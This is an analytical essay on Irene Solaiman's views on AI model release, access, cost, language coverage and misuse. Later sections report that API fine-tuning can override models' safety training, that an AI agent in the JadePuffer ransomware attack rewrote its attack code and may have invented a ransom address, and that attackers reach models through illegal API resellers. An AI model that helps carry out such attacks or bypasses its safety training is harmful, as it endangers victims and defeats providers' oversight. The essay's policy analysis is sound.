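Solaiman's own work on GPT-2 offered a better answer. It drew on the Middlebury group's tests of extremist fine-tuning, which were done before the full release. Any developer planning to publish weights could first ask outsiders to alter and misuse the model as harmfully as they can, then use the results to decide whether to publish. The outsiders wouldn't think of every alteration, but they would be testing the model in the form that misusers are likely to give it. Whoever later deploys an altered version would still have to test it for that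 use. McDermid thought that legal liability should generally lie with the manufacturer, but that it gets complicated once a user retrains the model. He suggested asking the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, to look into it.

### What the committee recommended

The committee's report, published in February 2024, reprinted Solaiman's diagram of the six levels of release and used "open access" to avoid the disputed term "open source". It also quoted her on how hard social issues are to measure. It credited her with saying that openness brings better transparency and improvements from the community, but the answer it cited was about researchers who lack access, and Draief had come closer to making the claim about openness.

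The Communications and Digital Committee's report states more bluntly than Solaiman did that there is no "undo" function for copies already downloaded. The committee still rejected a ban on highly capable open models as disproportionate and probably ineffective. Instead, it wanted mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, and powers to suspend a release, order a recall or make platforms take a model down. A take-down order would require Hugging Face to do what Solaiman had described as an option, but it wouldn't remove existing copies either. The committee also asked for accredited auditing standards and more consistent model cards, and warned that the tests mustn't create undue barriers for open developers.

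Solaiman and the committee differed most over compulsion. She had praised a voluntary norm, while the committee thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary agreements in the long term. The committee was writing about the leading labs' promises to let governments test their models, but the same worry applies to documentation, and later evidence supports the committee's view. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were reporting less about bias and environmental costs than they used to. One developer told them that evaluations often happen only if they help the product or "if regulation forces us." They call for policies that make developers disclose more, which is a firmer position than Solaiman took before the Lords.

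Outside assessment has grown much as she hoped. On the same scale from 0 to 3, Reuel and colleagues gave third-party evaluations an average of 2.64 for detail, against 0.77 for developers' own reports. Outsiders still depend on developers for facts such as what a model cost to train or how its data labelers were treated. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its work from the inside. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI agrees the scope with each and can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

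## From openness to access: a 2024 interview and a 2025 talk

Solaiman was the first guest on the Turing Test podcast, which the Finnish technology company Siili started in 2024. The House of Lords had questioned her mostly about rules, but on the podcast she talked about AI ethics more generally. Siili's article about the episode quotes her at length but isn't a transcript, so some of the phrasing may be the company's.

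She explained why fairness is harder to judge in a generative system than in a narrow one, which does a single job. Her example of a narrow system was a model that predicts home values. An auditor can compare its estimates with sale prices. If the estimates are, say, 8% too low in one neighborhood and about right everywhere else, the auditor can measure that gap and the developer can try to close it. A chatbot's eulogy or job reference has no equivalent figure to check it against, and the same chatbot also writes code and answers medical questions.

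Her contrast between narrow and generative systems is sound, although she made narrow systems seem simpler than they are. If buyers have long paid less for homes in some neighborhoods because of who lives there, a model can match the sale prices perfectly and still repeat the discrimination. For generative systems, she wanted developers to ask from the start who might be harmed by the output and how that varies between cultures. Those are good questions, but an auditor would still need something to measure.

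### Scraped data and neglected languages

Solaiman also told Siili that scraping whatever data is available to train a model is lazy and "potentially dangerous." She preferred datasets that developers put together for a particular application and that comply with the law.

Her own research shows that her advice is more useful to a company adapting a model to one task than to one training a general model from scratch. In *#IamthefutureofAI*, an undated Women in AI Ethics interview, she mentions her paper on PALMS, a method for adjusting a language model's behavior with a small dataset that reflects chosen values. But she tried it on GPT-3, which had already learned to write from more scraped web text than anyone could read through.

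She has a stronger case on languages, because scraping more of the web does little for a language with hardly any text online. Developers train most major language models mainly on English and other languages with plenty of data, or on poor-quality text in local languages, according to Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI*. Solaiman, who is of Bangladeshi descent, tested OpenAI's GPT models in Bengali. She also told Women in AI Ethics that researchers mostly study generative models in English and "from a Western lens."

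On the podcast she was hopeful that this would change as text in non-Latin scripts became cheaper to generate. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the software that splits text into tokens often cuts text in other scripts into smaller pieces than English text. If a sentence takes 10 tokens in English and 30 in Bengali, the Bengali speaker pays three times as much for it. In *Beyond Release*, the paper behind her 2025 talk, Solaiman and colleagues report that this software has improved greatly but price differences remain.

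By the 2025 talk, Solaiman had added a warning to this hope. Adding a language opens a system to the people who speak it, but a company that doesn't employ people who can read that language won't know what its users are doing. Solaiman said that monitoring use in languages with little data can be really hard, and that social media had already shown how badly this can go. The paper's example is Facebook's failure to control hate speech in Myanmar.

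### Available or accessible

Solaiman gave the talk on May 31, 2025, for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. She asked who in the room had used a language model through a text box and then who had hosted one themselves using Python, and far fewer had done the second.

Solaiman used the show of hands to introduce her main distinction. A system is available if its developer offers it to people, and accessible if they can use it in practice. Solaiman's 2023 six-level gradient measures only availability. She had started to separate availability from accessibility in her evidence to the Lords.

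*Beyond Release* divides access into three parts:

- **Resourcing** is the hardware and money that people need to run or use a system.
- **Technical usability** is how easily they can operate it, which depends on such things as chat windows, APIs, fine-tuning tools and licenses.
- **Utility** is whether it has the capabilities a particular group needs, such as working in their language or reading images. It doesn't include how well the model performs overall.

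Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the parts overlap. Fine-tuning, for example, takes both computing power and skill. For nearly every variable, they list a benefit and a risk without saying which is greater. The co-authors come from organizations as different as EleutherAI, which publishes its models, and the Center for AI Safety, and a footnote says that authorship doesn't imply agreement with everything in the paper. If they had judged whether each benefit outweighed its risk, the paper might have been harder for them all to sign, but it would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model.

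### What it takes to run Llama

Solaiman's example of a model that is available but hard to access was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone who accepts Meta's license can download its 405 billion weights. In the original format each weight takes two bytes, so the model needs 810 GB of memory just to load. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 GB, so loading the model takes at least eleven of them.

The model also needs working memory, which adds 123 GB at its maximum input of about 128,000 tokens. That brings the total to 933 GB and requires a twelfth processor. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $25,000, so the processors alone would cost $300,000. Electricity would add only about $13,000 a year at average American prices.

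Compressing each weight to one byte halves the memory to 405 GB, which fits on eight processors that together cost $200,000. Renting eight through Hugging Face cost $1,584 a day, or $578,160 a year. At that rate, renting them continuously would cost as much as buying them after a little over four months.

(One of the paper's figures is wrong by a factor of ten. It gives the cost of the rented model as $18.34 per million input tokens. But it also says that a request with 500 input tokens costs about 9.17 cents, and a million tokens would take 2,000 such requests, which is about $183. The true cost could be much lower if the machine handled many requests at once.)

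Commercial hosts can spread their costs over many customers, and some offered Llama 405B through an API for about $5 per million input tokens. Although few people could run the model themselves, many could use it this way, much as they would use a closed model. But they couldn't study its internals, alter it freely or keep a version that nobody else could change, which are among the main advantages of having the weights. Those advantages matter most to researchers, and fully fine-tuning the model takes 3.25 TB of memory, or about 41 H100s. Widder and colleagues' objection that open weights don't help people who lack computing power is therefore much stronger for research than for everyday use.

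### Comparing four models

The paper compares Llama with three other models that scored near the top of a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025. In the talk, Solaiman said one of them was GPT-4o, but the tables in the version of the paper posted that February cover the older GPT-4.

| Model | Processors for running a copy | API price per million tokens (input / output) | Languages listed |
|---|---|---|---|
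| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 12 H100s, about $300,000 | $5 / $16 | 8 |
| DeepSeek v3 (open-weight) | 8 H200s, about $256,000 | $0.27 / $1.10 | 71 |
| GPT-4 (closed) | Not possible | $10 / $30 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | Not possible | $3 / $15 | 13 |

Open weights didn't guarantee a low price. Claude, which is closed, cost less through an API than Llama did, while DeepSeek was far cheaper than both. The language counts come from documentation, so they don't show how well a model writes in each language. They would still matter to a Bengali speaker, because Bengali is on the lists for DeepSeek and GPT-4 but not those for Llama and Claude.

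Solaiman and colleagues conclude that similar considerations apply to open-weight and closed models. That's true of much of what they compare. People could fine-tune all four models and use them through some kind of chat window and API. But the first column is an important exception, because nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could run a private copy of GPT-4 or Claude.

### The part she hadn't thought through

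Early in the talk, Solaiman showed her 2023 gradient again, pointed to the words "broader integration" at the bottom, and said she hadn't thought that part through at the time. Since then, small open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, had shown that developers can often build open models into products and services all over the world. She now saw a race over this wider ecosystem as well as one to build the most powerful system.

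Small models avoid most of the resourcing problem. Microsoft's phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion weights, so even at two bytes each it needs under 8 GB of memory, about a hundredth of what Llama 405B needs. It can run on a phone, and its test results were comparable to GPT-3.5's. DeepSeek also offered small models trained to imitate its R1 model, including one with 8 billion weights that could run on a personal computer.

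*Beyond Release* gives stability as another reason for their spread. A provider can change the model behind its API without telling anyone, and a customer's product may stop working properly. A company with its own copy of the weights doesn't have that problem, so it can safely build the model into something it expects to maintain for years.

This is a change from 2023, when her argument was mostly about research, auditing and who holds power. She gave no figures in the talk for how widely developers had adopted small models, and the paper leaves open at what point they start to prefer open-weight models. The mechanism is still convincing because these models are cheap and their users don't depend on a supplier.

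It also weakens Solaiman's reassurance that the cost of running large models keeps out some harmful actors, along with some researchers. That barrier hardly exists for a model that runs on a laptop. Even for large models, it probably hinders researchers more than harmful actors, because a criminal gang can pay for computing out of its profits or use stolen accounts, and a graduate student can't.

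### Does ease of use drive misuse?

Solaiman argued that an easy interface helps people misuse a system whether or not its weights are public. Her example was the Tesla Cybertruck that exploded on January 1, 2025. She said that "one of the attackers" had blown it up in front of Trump Tower after he "workshopped his attack with ChatGPT." The explosion was actually outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, and there was only one attacker, an American soldier. She was right about ChatGPT, which police said he had used while planning the attack.

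The case shows that keeping a model's weights private doesn't stop a violent person from using it. It doesn't show that ChatGPT made the attack possible, since the attacker might have found the same information with a search engine. Nor does it show that the interface mattered, because a product with so many users will turn up in some crimes even if it contributes nothing to them. To test her claim, researchers would need to compare how often people misuse the same model with and without an easy interface.

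Sexual deepfakes fit that comparison most closely. Image models were already available when other developers used them to build simple apps for "undressing" people in photographs. Solaiman and colleagues note that minors have both used these apps and been victims of them. Few teenagers would have set up an image model themselves to do this to a classmate. The Spaces that AI Forensics tested in 2026 fit the same pattern, and they ran on Hugging Face's own site.

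Customers can fine-tune several closed models through an API, and the paper cites research showing that this can override the models' safety training, even when the customer means no harm. A developer that keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning has therefore given up some control.

AI agents now do some of the work in cybercrime that used to require skill, which can let unskilled people do serious damage. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack called JadePuffer, in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and continued. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, the security company that uncovered the attack, said that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. But the agent handled the extortion badly. It may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it didn't encrypt the data in a way that would have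 let the victim recover it.

The most direct evidence on open and closed models comes from the British government. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. Attackers were using ready-made hacking frameworks, designed for testing defenses, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers provide unauthorized access to closed models, which stay on a provider's computers.

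This supports Solaiman's view fairly well. Attackers used whichever model they could get cheaply, and the frameworks supplied the technical usability. The agency said the tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. However, it didn't say how many attacks used each kind of model, so its finding can't show that the two kinds are equally dangerous.

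### Copies that nobody can recall

The main objection to Solaiman's framing is that, although ease of use affects how many people misuse a system, the release method affects whether anyone can stop them. When a video of a ChatGPT-powered sentry gun spread online in January 2025, OpenAI cut off the developer's access. It couldn't have cut off someone running an open-weight model at home, and it might never have known about the project if the developer hadn't posted the video.

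Solaiman and colleagues concede in *Beyond Release* that nobody can monitor a model running on someone's own hardware. Weights can also spread without any hosting platform. The paper cites a 2023 social media post saying people around Stanford were passing Llama's weights on USB sticks.

The same problem applies to what Solaiman told Siili about responsibility. She said that everyone involved has a role, and that it's essential to hold users accountable when they clearly intend harm, as with non-consensual content. That is fair, but it is hardest to do for the systems that Hugging Face distributes, which people can run on their own computers. A provider with accounts and logs can help the police identify a user who makes such images, but someone who makes them on a private computer leaves no such record. Investigators then have to start from the images, if the victim finds them.

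Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee control either. A service that handles millions of requests a day can't examine each one closely, and Solaiman pointed out that overly strict safeguards make a model useless to legitimate customers. As the resellers in the British report show, people can also get around a provider's account checks, but a provider that discovers a resold account can at least close it.

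The lack of such control over downloaded copies matters more as small models improve, because more people can then run a capable model privately. Once a developer has published one, potential victims have to do most of the work of preventing harm. According to Martin, the British agency was fairly encouraging about that, saying that current attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect and that standard security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.
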